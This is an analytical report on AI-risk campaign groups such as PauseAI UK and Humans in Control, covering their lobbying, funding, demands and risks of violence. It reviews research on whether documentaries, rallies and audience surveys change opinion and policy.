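The documented AI cases come mainly from PauseAI UK's own account. One is the letter politicians sent to Google DeepMind in August 2025. TIME's article on the letter established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the Institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK calls this notable but does not claim credit for it.

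PauseAI UK's letter may have embarrassed Google into cooperating. But Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, which gave it another reason to take outside testing seriously, and it may have planned to share the new model anyway. Separating these explanations would require evidence from inside the company. PauseAI UK was certainly responsible for the letter and, through it, much of the publicity.

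The evidence is better for the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025. Westminster Hall is the second debating chamber of the House of Commons, where MPs can get a reply from a minister but cannot pass laws. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted notes for speeches. Miller believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used the notes. Mohamed later asked the group for help with questions in Parliament and tabled one of its amendments to a cyber-security bill, which would require the AI Security Institute to be told about attacks that use AI in new ways.

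When an MP tables an amendment that a group wrote, the group's influence is about as easy to trace as it ever is in lobbying. But any MP can table an amendment, and amendments rarely pass without votes from the governing party, to which none of the three MPs belongs. Lake stayed friendly but did not table the amendment.

PauseAI has been bolder about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In its notice for the February march, PauseAI demanded that the heads of AI companies support a pause "in principle", meaning they would pause if everyone else did and auditors checked. Hassabis had told a journalist that he would. PauseAI declared "one down, two to go" and said it had first made the demand two years earlier. It offers no evidence that Hassabis was responding to PauseAI, and he had committed himself to little, since the condition may never be met.

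In these cases, a handful of well-informed people wrote a letter, a memo and an amendment, much as any small lobbying group would, and constituents played little part. The cases show that PauseAI UK can get heard, but they barely test whether twenty voters in an MP's office would have more effect.

### Which demands emerge

A growing movement can still make the wrong demands. The February march brought together people with very different complaints about AI, a mix that Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls both a challenge and an opportunity. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that safety, labour, art and democracy campaigners had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

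PauseAI Global says that people who came because of present harms also agreed on a pause at the assembly that ended the march. Pull the Plug's own material shows less sign of this agreement. In November the group was advertising a second "March Against the Machines" for 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march. In its publicity it objected to misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and called for "greater democratic oversight and regulation", but did not mention superintelligence or a pause. An environmental levy on data centres might satisfy some of its supporters but would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

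PauseAI proposes a global pause that would last until an international agency decides that more powerful systems can be developed safely. A short or one-sided pause might not make anyone safer. If one country stopped, companies elsewhere could take the lead with less care. If every country stopped training large systems but kept making chips and doing research, the first company to resume could make a sudden leap.

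Once researchers know how to make superhuman AI safe, PauseAI UK wants the agency to control any such system before its release and to be able to use it to enforce the agreement. That would give one institution more power than any government has ever had. As a safeguard, a large enough group of countries could veto a system's release. This would protect countries that fear being left out of the benefits, but it would not obviously protect anyone from the agency itself. A campaign against concentrated power in Silicon Valley should expect hard questions about the agency's power.

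PauseAI UK has also begun campaigning for a smaller demand that is easier to defend, a law that would make developers liable for harm from AI. It considers this the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Liability would make companies more careful about harms they might have to pay for, but it would protect much less against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

### Polarisation and lost access

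Humans in Control says it works in a politically diverse coalition, but the October walkout makes this harder to believe. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control among 18 partners. The others include the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE, and none is recognisably conservative.

Humans in Control can fairly say that it should work with anyone who shares its aim and would join a conservative walkout too. Since Humans First failed to keep left and right together, separate events may be more realistic. Still, a Republican in New Hampshire who looked up the group before a talk would find that page. If Republican candidates conclude that AI safeguards are a left-wing cause, Humans in Control will have damaged its chances in half the primaries it hopes to influence.

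Protests may also make it harder for other people to get access to officials. A policy expert who has spent a year winning an official's trust might not want that official to associate the subject with placards about extinction. But protesters outside could also prompt the official to meet the expert. PauseAI UK's experience is mildly encouraging. It publicly accused Google DeepMind, one of Britain's most admired technology companies, of breaking its word, and several MPs who had signed the letter then spoke in the debate PauseAI UK helped to organise. It is harder to find out how the letter affected other groups' relations with Google DeepMind.

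### Violence

The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had used PauseAI's open chat server, which is the clearest warning that a campaign's audience may include someone dangerous. Groups already had rules against violence. PauseAI promised that the February march would be "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police" so that families could come. PauseAI Global has members sign a code of conduct and says it will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence.

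A code of conduct works on people who want to belong to the group. It can keep a march peaceful and give organisers grounds to expel someone. It has much less influence on a stranger who joins an open chat server without signing anything and reads that humanity may have only a few years left. PauseAI needs its server to be open because new local groups find members there. The moderators therefore matter more than the code of conduct. They need to notice when someone starts to talk about named people as targets, and be willing to call the police.

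Campaigners also argue that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because they give frightened people something useful to do and friends who would talk them out of violence. This is plausible, and the case of one suspect who had been in contact with PauseAI doesn't refute it, since no one knows how many others calmed down after they found a group. But even after a chapter has spent years meeting politely with legislators, one attack can give officials a reason to cancel future meetings.

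### Whether donor-funded groups are grassroots

The word "grassroots" suggests that ordinary people started a group, pay for it and run it. Humans in Control began with a founder, paid staff and a national plan, and then looked for volunteers. It announced its new director and appealed for money on LessWrong, a forum whose readers have discussed the dangers of AI for years. A critic could say that people already convinced of those dangers are hiring organisers to make it look as if there is popular demand. The Dossier made much the same charge against Humans First.

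Humans in Control responds to the suspicion that AI companies control it partly through its rules on donations. It accepts money from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or most senior executives. This is a reasonable defence, although some ordinary employees own very valuable shares, and the rule doesn't make the group popular. The group also asks for small monthly gifts to widen its base of donors, and for larger gifts over several years to support its staff.

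PauseAI can cite its lack of money as evidence that it is not an industry front, since an industry front would not have run short of £100,000. But until 2026 its British chapter depended on a single funder, PauseAI Global, rather than on members' dues. The French chapter is more independent, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. Pull The Plug says a small group of ordinary people set it up, and it collects donations through a crowdfunding site.

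Volunteers can be sincere even when donors fund their group. The hundred or so people who regularly turn out for PauseAI UK are unpaid, and the civil rights and labour movements both had paid organisers. Who makes the decisions is a better test of whether a group is grassroots than who funds it. In Humans in Control, staff set the strategy and use training and community agreements to keep volunteers to it. A local PauseAI group can choose its activities, but it can't keep the name if it stops calling for a pause. Both organisations have a sensible reason for these limits, since a group that let its newest members rewrite its aims could soon be campaigning about something else. But members are then joining someone else's campaign, and the groups should tell them so when they join.

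The funding shortfall tested how much PauseAI UK depends on donors. Its guaranteed funding ran out in June, but it still got hundreds of people to march to Downing Street in November.

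## What studies of earlier films and protests found

Hundreds of people marched to Downing Street in November 2026. Working out what they changed requires an estimate of what would have happened without the march (the counterfactual), which can't be inferred from the size of the crowd. If a minister announces tougher rules a week after a march, only the rules that the minister would not have announced otherwise count as its effect.

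Researchers can't observe what would have happened without an event, so they look for people or places that missed it but otherwise resemble those that had it. The usual obstacle is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between people who attend an event, or answer a survey about it, and people who don't. Someone who attends a documentary about AI was probably more worried about AI than their neighbours before it started. A researcher who compared the two the next day would mistake that existing difference for an effect of the film.

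The best attempts to solve these problems come from other causes, mainly climate change, gas drilling and the American Tea Party. Research on films is limited. In a review for climate filmmakers, Connect4Climate (2024) notes that most academic work covers a few well-known titles and has mixed results. Viewers generally become more concerned, and often more motivated, but researchers have only occasionally checked what viewers did afterwards.

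### Surveys before and after a film

The simplest way to measure a film's effect is to question viewers just before and just after they see it. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, did this with one sample of ordinary cinema-goers and one of students. The film is a 2006 documentary in which Al Gore, the former American vice-president, explains climate change. After watching it, people knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned, and were more willing to cut their own emissions. According to The Conversation's *Ten years on*, Nolan found a month later that this willingness had not necessarily led to action.

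Each viewer serves as their own comparison in this design, so it doesn't matter that they cared more than other people to begin with. The design works well over two hours in a cinema, where little else happens to viewers, but badly over a month, when they also read the news and talk to friends. Even a perfect measurement would show only how the film affected the kind of people who went to see it.

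*Attitudes towards CO2 taxation* shows why it is hard to measure a film's effect by comparing surveys taken months apart. Its researchers asked people about a carbon tax on petrol in September and December 2006, and found much more support in December. Gore's film came out between the surveys, but so did the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and the media covered both heavily. The surveys can't show how much each contributed. Polls of Americans about AI in March and October 2026 would have the same problem, because *The AI Doc* and the Hugging Face break-in both fell between those dates.

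An experiment can deal with selection by showing the material to people who didn't choose it. *An inconvenient truth?* used an experiment because an earlier survey had found that better-informed people felt less responsible for global warming, but couldn't establish which caused which. The Conversation reports that participants who saw clips from Gore's film felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived. This is better evidence that the film itself affects people, but only in the short term and under unusual conditions, since few organisers can persuade uninterested people to watch clips.

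### Following viewers for three months

Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, examined whether a frightening film leads people to act, and whether the effect lasts. She studied *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film in which an old man in a ruined world of 2055 looks back at footage from 2008 and asks why nobody prevented the disaster. The film resembles *The AI Doc* more than Gore's lecture does, because it combines real interviews with a possible catastrophe. Its makers aimed to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

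Howell and her helpers attended 21 screenings at an Edinburgh arts cinema over five days, approached people at random in the foyer and offered them a £5 voucher to take part. Of these, 241 answered questions before and after the film, and 162 answered again 10 to 14 weeks later.

| Share of viewers | Before | Straight after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about climate change | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
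| Motivated to do something about it | 90.2% | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Believe they can help to stop it getting worse | 85.7% | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Think it is worth lobbying politicians | 89.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Say they already do as much as they can | 64.5% | 52.8% | 57.7% |

(Figures from Howell. The last column covers only those who answered the follow-up, who were slightly more engaged than the rest from the start.)

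Viewers left feeling more motivated, more able to help, and less satisfied with what they were already doing. By the follow-up, motivation and the sense of being able to help had returned to about their starting levels. Concern hardly changed at any point, but it had almost no room to rise because four in five viewers had already chosen the highest rating.

Fewer people thought lobbying was worthwhile three months after seeing the film than before. Howell suggests that the scandal over British MPs' expenses, which broke in the meantime, put people off politicians. If so, the film might have had a lasting effect that the scandal hid. She had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't seen the film, so she couldn't separate its effect from the scandal's.

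Behaviour looks better than attitudes, at least at first. About 60% of those who replied attributed at least one action to the film, from buying local food to flying less. Campaigners will care more about the political actions:

- 45 of the 162 were trying to raise awareness among people they knew, or doing so more than before.
- 20 had sent a message to a politician.
- 12 had attended a rally outside the Scottish Parliament.
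- 7 had become actively involved in a campaign group, or more involved.

These figures rely on viewers' own accounts of why they acted. Howell in effect asked them to judge what they would have done without the film, and people who liked it may have given it too much credit. A viewer who already planned to write to their MP could sincerely say the film was the reason.

The chief weakness is that much of the audience already supported climate campaigns. In the year before the film, 62% had given money to a group that campaigned on climate change, and 36% were already active in one. Howell calls this largely preaching to the converted. She contrasts it with a British study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood climate disaster film, in which only 5% of viewers had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films. A campaigner who wants to reach new people might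 do better with a thriller, as the Rotary club in North Carolina did, although scientists objected to that film's accuracy.

Howell's results offer some reassurance about the effects of fear. About seven in ten viewers thought it at least likely that climate change would devastate the world by 2055 as the film depicted, which she says is more than the science supports on that timescale. Yet most did not give up, and those who thought the disaster more likely tended to take more action afterwards. But these viewers already knew what to do and often belonged to a group that would support them, and Howell warns against assuming that a general audience would respond the same way.

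When she asked what stopped people from doing more, 71% of those who wanted to do more lobbying or awareness-raising said they lacked time. This gives some support to PauseAI's advice to have people write their letters before they leave the room.

### Comparing places near and far from a cinema

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, examined purchases of carbon offsets rather than survey answers. A carbon offset is a payment to a project that reduces emissions, such as a wind farm, to make up for the buyer's own. Carbonfund, an American non-profit, gave him records of 12,902 offsets bought between March 2006 and March 2008, with the date and the buyer's zip code. The distributor of *An Inconvenient Truth* gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas had shown the film.

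He then compared buyers within ten miles of one of those areas with buyers farther away. People near the cinemas bought more offsets even when the film wasn't showing, so a direct comparison would have overstated the film's effect. Jacobsen compared changes in purchases, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If purchases rose by 10% far from the cinemas and by 65% near them in a given month, the 10% would be treated as the national trend, and only the remaining relative increase of 50% (1.65 ÷ 1.10 = 1.5) would be attributed to the film.

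Jacobsen estimated that the film raised Carbonfund's offset sales near the cinemas by roughly 50% in June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its revenue. His estimates ranged from 45% to 63%, depending on the statistical model. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in those areas over the two months, and he calculates that 182 of them, worth about $16,000, would not have sold without the film.

The method assumes that both sets of places would have followed the same trend without the film. That could be wrong, because the distributor favoured areas with more liberal voters, and something else that summer might have prompted liberals to buy offsets. Jacobsen's checks make this less likely. Offset purchases in the two sets of places followed similar trends before and after the release, and the effect seemed to weaken with distance from a cinema, though he couldn't measure that pattern precisely.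 When he adjusted for differences between their residents, the estimate fell only to about 40%.

The increase was fading by August and was gone by October. An offset typically covered a year, so satisfied buyers should have returned in the summer of 2007, but there was no sign that they did. Carbonfund often emailed its customers, but never to tell them that their year was up, and Jacobsen wonders whether a reminder would have helped. For campaigners, the lesson may be that the follow-up was poor, rather than that films have no lasting effects.

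Few people bought carbon offsets, so even a 50% increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen roughly estimated that the film led to 7,280 extra offset sales across the American market, enough to cancel a year's emissions from about 5,500 homes. The film earned about $22.5 million in cinemas that summer. *The AI Doc* took less than $1.3 million in its first two weeks, and its viewers had nothing comparable to buy.

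Jacobsen points out that the film would have mattered much more if it had also shifted public opinion. Pew found that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. He thinks it plausible that the film caused some of the rise. But campaigners who credit the film with the rise are guessing, because the figure is national and there is no unaffected group to compare it with.

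### *Gasland* and the fracking bans

The closest precedent for what AI-risk campaigners hope to do is *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary by Josh Fox about hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Drilling companies force water, sand and chemicals into shale rock to release natural gas. Fox visited people living near the wells, some of whom set fire to their tap water. He told viewers to organise against drilling where they lived, and local people and non-profits showed the film in libraries, schools and cinemas.

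In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) examined whether these screenings led to protests, and whether the protests led to bans, in four states above the Marcellus Shale, a huge gas deposit under the eastern United States. More than 240 towns and cities in those states had banned fracking. Fox supplied a list of his screenings. The researchers took the dates of anti-fracking events from an activist website's calendar and most of the ban dates from a campaign group's documents.

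Their statistical model works roughly like this:

1. It covers 3,322 towns and cities on each of 1,038 days, from July 2010 to May 2013, which gives about 3.4 million observations.
2. For each place and day, the data show whether there was an anti-fracking event, whether the council passed a ban, and whether anyone had recently screened *Gasland* within five miles.
3. The model estimates how much a recent screening multiplies the chance of an event on a given day. If a town normally has a one in a thousand chance, a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to one and a half in a thousand.
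4. After each event, the clock restarts for that town. A town that passes a ban drops out of the analysis of bans, because it has nothing left to pass.
5. The model adjusts for other things that could explain the pattern, including population, income, unemployment, votes for Barack Obama, jobs in oil and gas, nearby wells, known water contamination and the number of local non-profits.

Statisticians call this a Cox model, or hazard model, and medical researchers often use it to study how long patients survive. It suits a question about timing because it uses the day each event happened, not just whether it happened.

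The paper's coefficients imply that the chance of an anti-fracking event was about 45% higher in the two months after a screening. Averaged over four months, it was only about 19% higher, which suggests that little of this increase remained in the third and fourth months. On the day of the screening, the chance was about fourteen times the normal level. The researchers counted any gathering to organise opposition, including a small debate in a library, which makes the same-day figure less impressive. Activists may have listed the screening, or the discussion after it, as an anti-fracking event.

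The results for bans are harder to interpret. Places that held more anti-fracking events were clearly more likely to ban fracking. Places with screenings were also more likely to ban it, but that link fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers controlled for these events. Vasi and colleagues conclude that screenings contributed to bans indirectly, by encouraging people to mobilise.

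This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion implies. If screenings worked mainly through events, accounting for the events should have removed most of the link between screenings and bans, but it removed only about a fifth. The rest may reflect some other way that screenings influence councils, such as private conversations with councillors, or something about the towns that chose to show the film.

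### Who decides where to show the film

The main weakness of the *Gasland* study is that nobody assigned screenings to towns at random. Organisers chose where to show the film, and they had good reason to choose places where people were already angry. For example, residents alarmed by a gas company's permit application might form a group, screen *Gasland*, hold a protest two weeks later and win a ban in the spring. The data would show a screening followed by a protest and a ban, but the same residents might have protested and won the ban without the film.

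The problem is worse in the cities where council members organised the screenings, because a councillor who shows an anti-fracking film to constituents has probably already decided how to vote.

To check this, Vasi and colleagues also compared places that had screenings with similar places that had none. Screenings still predicted more events within the next two months. The comparison helps account for differences that researchers can measure, such as income or distance from a well, but it can't rule out unrecorded ones, such as a determined retired teacher who moved to only one of the towns. Fox could have provided a much cleaner test by choosing at random which of the towns that asked for a copy received one.

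Studies also tend to cover films that were unusually successful. Vasi and colleagues observe that film-makers release hundreds of political documentaries a year and that most produce little discussion or activism. *Gasland*, which they studied, was nominated for an Oscar after a television premiere on HBO that its producers say reached three million people. In June 2010 more than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking also mentioned the film. Vasi and colleagues expect their findings to apply to documentaries that become widely popular. *The AI Doc* has reached far fewer people in cinemas, though home viewing may have added substantially to its audience.

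A town's total number of non-profits predicted both protests and bans, while its number of environmental groups did not. The opposition seems to have grown out of general civic groups, often through temporary coalitions. This is encouraging for a campaign that approaches Rotary clubs and churches instead of waiting for AI-risk groups to form. Bans also spread between neighbouring places, so one council's decision may lead others nearby to follow. But the gas industry responded with films of its own, and an AI campaign that began to succeed can expect the same from an industry with far more money.

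### Rain on the Tea Party's rallies

As with screenings, it is hard to tell whether a large rally changes local opinion or happens where opinion has already changed. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate these two possibilities.

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, it held more than 500 rallies, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people in total. Rain keeps some people at home, and which rallies it fell on was close to random, because the organisers had fixed the date long before anyone could forecast the weather and a county's politics don't affect whether it rains there.

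The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. The two groups had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. Some places are wetter than others in April, so the researchers also adjusted for how likely rain was in each county. They then used rain as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of protest turnout.

Protest turnout had a surprisingly large effect. An extra protester for every thousand residents raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.9 percentage points, and each additional protester brought the party well over one additional vote. Members of Congress voted more conservatively if their districts had large rallies, and Democrats were more likely to retire if their districts had no rain on the day of the protests.

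The effects also lasted much longer than those of the films. The election came a year and a half after the rallies, and the influence on members of Congress did not shrink over that time. Counties where the weather was dry for the first rallies had more Tea Party activists online and bigger rallies the following year. Madestam and colleagues think the first rallies mattered because people met there and went on to form local groups, a shift from what Hahrie Han calls mobilising to what she calls organising. They cite interviews by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that the founders of such groups often hadn't known one another beforehand.

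This is hard to explain as politicians simply learning what voters thought. Sunny weather is not evidence of local opinion, and polls and elections should have corrected any false impression over time.

The main weakness is the assumption that rain affected politics only by reducing attendance. Rain may also have made the rallies miserable for those who came, or kept local reporters away. In either case, the results would still show that the rallies mattered, but the estimated effect per protester would be too high. The estimate also applies mainly to people who attend only in dry weather. They may be more moderate than the most committed protesters and have more friends left to persuade.

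To check that their result was not a coincidence, the researchers tested rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as that of 15 April 2009. This makes the study better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of film releases and screenings, although it covers only one movement, during a financial crisis.

### How far the results carry over to AI risk

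The film studies agree fairly well that measurable effects faded within about four months, whether researchers looked at offsets, protests or feelings. There is no obvious reason to expect the effects of a film about AI to last longer, except that alarming news about AI may keep reminding viewers of the film.

A short burst of activity can be enough if someone can make a lasting decision before it ends. This was the main advantage of the anti-fracking campaign. A resident could see *Gasland* in March, attend a meeting in April and watch the council vote in May, and the ban would remain after interest faded. Humans in Control wants commitments from presidential candidates in 2028 and executive action in 2029. A viewer whose interest lasts four months will not help with either unless they join a team during that time.

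*Gasland* also had advantages that had little to do with timing. It showed viewers an easily understood harm to people like them, in their own region. The people responsible had applied for permits, which a local council could refuse. Campaigns about superintelligence do not yet have these advantages, and the break-in at Hugging Face did most people no harm.

Control of the most advanced AI systems depends mainly on a few national governments and on agreements between them. A town council can't order OpenAI to stop training a model. Even a successful national campaign could leave a rival country free to continue development, which is why PauseAI wants a treaty. No study of films or rallies has tested whether local pressure can produce a treaty.

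The Tea Party study is the best answer to this objection, because researchers found that local rallies affected votes in Congress. The finding is relevant to American campaigners who want Congress to require independent tests of AI models. But Tea Party supporters who wanted smaller government in 2010 could vote Republican, while people who want a pause on advanced AI have no such obvious choice, since the parties have not clearly divided over it. The lack of a clear divide also makes it harder for members of Congress to know which voters they would lose by doing nothing.

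AI protests have also been smaller. One extra protester for every thousand residents would mean about 9,000 people in a city the size of London, while the highest estimate for November's march was about 1,000. Small rallies might still matter if they help future organisers find one another, and the Tea Party evidence gives some reason to hope so. But the study's figures can't reliably be used to estimate an AI protest's effect from its size, because nobody knows whether an effect that appeared across hundreds of large rallies exists at all for a few dozen people outside an office.

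The response to Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change suggests another limit. The encyclical met political hostility, and conservatives who had heard of it did not become more worried about climate change. Fracking and taxes were also divisive issues, but the campaigns on them could win by mobilising people who already leaned their way. An international agreement on AI would have to survive changes of government, so it would need support across party lines.

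### Data centres as the nearest equivalent

Local disputes over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers behind AI, are much more like those over fracking. Residents can see the site, hear the fans, and worry about their water and their electricity bills without having to imagine the future. Above all, councils or local voters can often refuse permission, and voters backed nearly all the limits put to them in November 2026.

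Those results show what voters wanted, but a film, a neighbour's leaflet or a rise in electricity bills could each have persuaded them. Researchers could adapt the *Gasland* method fairly easily, since councils record the dates of their decisions and hosts usually advertise their screenings. They would face the same difficulty, which is that some organisers choose towns where a fight has already begun.

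People who fear losing control of AI have two good reasons to join disputes over data centres. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, so widespread refusals to allow data centres could make training slower and more expensive. Campaigning against a data centre also gives people practice in running meetings and lobbying officials, and the experience of winning, which would take years in a campaign for a treaty.

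The arguments against are at least as strong. A town that bans fracking keeps the gas under its land in the ground, but a company that can't build a data centre in one county can apply in the next one, or in another country. Vasi and colleagues found that places with high unemployment were less likely to ban fracking, and poorer towns may likewise accept data centres that richer ones refuse. The local campaign would then have blocked a data centre without stopping the company from training the same model elsewhere.

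The opponents also want different things. In the August survey reported in Talking Points Memo, far more people objected to environmental damage than expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. A developer could satisfy many of them with cleaner power, quieter cooling and a promise to pay for new electricity lines. Campaigners who had joined the opposition in order to slow AI would then have to explain to their allies why they were still opposed.

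## How AI-risk campaigns measure their own results

Researchers studying *Gasland* had to work out years later where people had shown the film and what happened next. An AI-risk group can track its results more easily because it has its own sign-up sheets and can write to everyone on them six months after an event. Even so, most figures that groups publish describe the event itself.

### A ladder of measures

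The table runs from the weakest measure to the strongest, judged by how close each comes to what campaigners ultimately want.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | How many people came | What they thought, and whether they already agreed |
| Show of hands | What people will admit in front of their neighbours | How much they changed, and in what way |
| Exit survey | Opinions within minutes of the event | Whether the change lasts |
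| Sign-ups | Who left an email address | Who ever opens the emails |
| Activity after six months | Who still gives time | Who would have joined anyway |
| Contacts with legislators | Letters, calls and meetings | Whether the legislator did anything differently |
| Change in votes or law | The outcome that campaigners want | Who or what caused it |

The higher a result is on the ladder, the harder it is to tell who caused it. A host who counts forty people at a screening can be fairly sure that they came because of the screening. Nobody can be as sure that the screening led to a law, because ministers, companies, journalists and other campaigns will all have played a part. A result near the top can therefore be weaker evidence of a campaign's effect than one lower down. Google's decision to give a government institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro probably matters more than one MP's amendment,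 but PauseAI UK can trace the amendment to its own draft.

Video makers have their own measure, viewing time. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated the cost-effectiveness of AI-safety video makers from minutes viewed per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. This is a sensible way for a donor to compare two channels, but the adjustments are matters of judgement. Viewing time is still a form of attendance, so a channel could do well on it even if no viewer joined a group or wrote a letter.

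### The show of hands in Piedmont

*The AI Doc* played on 26 September 2026 at the high school theatre in Piedmont, a small, wealthy Californian city surrounded by Oakland. In a show of hands, the audience favoured "more worried". This vote is poor evidence of what the evening achieved, though the film may well have worried people.

The audience was unusual. Each ticket required a $50 donation to a group that raises money for the local schools, according to Piedmont Makers' *Will AI Save or End the World?* (2026). The panellists were Piedmont residents, including Anthropic's chief legal officer and an "AI Futurist" from Microsoft. People who pay $50 to hear neighbours from the AI industry are likely to have followed the subject already, and some may work in it.

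It is also unclear what the people who raised their hands were worried about. Piedmont Exedra's *AI doc screening, community talk moderated by Bloomberg’s Emily Chang* encouraged high school students to come because the evening would cover university choices, careers and the skills that young people will need. Some parents might have been thinking about their children's degrees rather than about losing control of AI, but they would count as "more worried" along with campaigners who want a treaty.

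A show of hands has other faults that a larger or more typical audience would not fix. People have to remember how worried they were when they arrived, and they can see how others vote. Someone who moved from calm to slightly uneasy counts the same as someone who decided to change careers. Anyone who arrived very worried and left very worried has no way to show it.

Neither notice mentioned a letter to write or a group to join, so the organisers probably had no further action by attendees to count. That isn't a failing, since they were holding a community discussion and raising money for schools. A campaign group that borrowed the format could measure its results better by asking each person to rate their worry from 0 to 10 on a paper slip before the film and again at the end, and to write down what worried them most. This would take about five minutes.

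Written surveys can have the same fault as a show of hands if they ask people how their views have changed. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that after three minutes of educational material, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, though only 21% were "much more concerned", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read about a danger would find it hard to say they were less concerned, and "more" may mean only a very small change.

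### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, measures the effect of media coverage by asking people the same questions before and after they see it. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, reports its first study, of 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In each of ten surveys, 50 people answered questions, read or watched a news item about AI and extinction, and then answered again.

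Participants in the study listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, though this varied from 26% to 64% depending on the news item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The second result is more trustworthy because it is an average estimate, which takes falls into account as well as rises. The 40% figure counts everyone who moved AI up the list and subtracts nobody who moved it down. If an article had no effect, but one person in ten carelessly moved AI up the list the second time and another one in ten moved it down, this method would record a 10% gain in awareness.

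Both results may also overstate how many people the article persuaded. People who have just read that AI might cause extinction are likely to mention AI when asked about extinction, even if they found the article unconvincing. The Observatory had no control group that read about something else, and it did not question anyone again later. Georgiadis notes that in previous research about half of such effects tended to persist. That may be a fair guess for AI, but the study did not test it.

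In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a question about concern. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The organisation suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, because awareness rose among 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist but only about 30% of those who saw either of two Fox News items.

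The suggestion is plausible, but each item had only 50 viewers, and the items covered different topics. The Economist's was about how to stop AI going rogue, while one of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns over AI. Researchers could test whether the outlet matters by showing people the same article under different outlets' names. A companion study, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, comes a little closer to politics. Its participants said before and after the news item whether they supported a six-month pause in training more powerful models and how likely they were to vote, though telling a survey company that you would vote for a pause takes no effort.

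One reader of the first study objected to defining success as "X% more people now have a new nightmare" and asked for a measure that did not treat terrified people as a good thing. Another suggested asking people whether they wanted to fund AI safety research. Someone on the Observatory's side replied that some distress is unavoidable and that people have a right to know. Both points are reasonable, but the second reader's measure is better for a campaign, because campaigners want policy to change and fear is at most a means to that.

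### Awareness that rises without an event

The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked new groups of about 300 Americans to list likely causes of extinction, which shows how opinion changes among people who have not just seen a campaign's material. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

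The title claims too much, because people who answer paid online surveys are not a random sample of the public. The post itself says that the 34% isn't very meaningful alone. The rise is more informative, because the question and recruitment method stayed the same. With 300 people in each survey, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point increase. The organisation was less careful about an earlier rise from 6.9% to 12.3%, which it described as growth of 178% instead of 78%.

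A group that surveyed its audience in December 2025 and again the following autumn could therefore have credited its talk with a ten-point rise that also occurred among people who had not attended one.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes, setting out the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

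Attendees answered questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
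|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(Figures from Kestin and Soares. The last row includes one person who had heard nothing before.)

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% because the middle person moved up one range, and the ranges are 20 points wide. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and about six in ten people did not change their answer.

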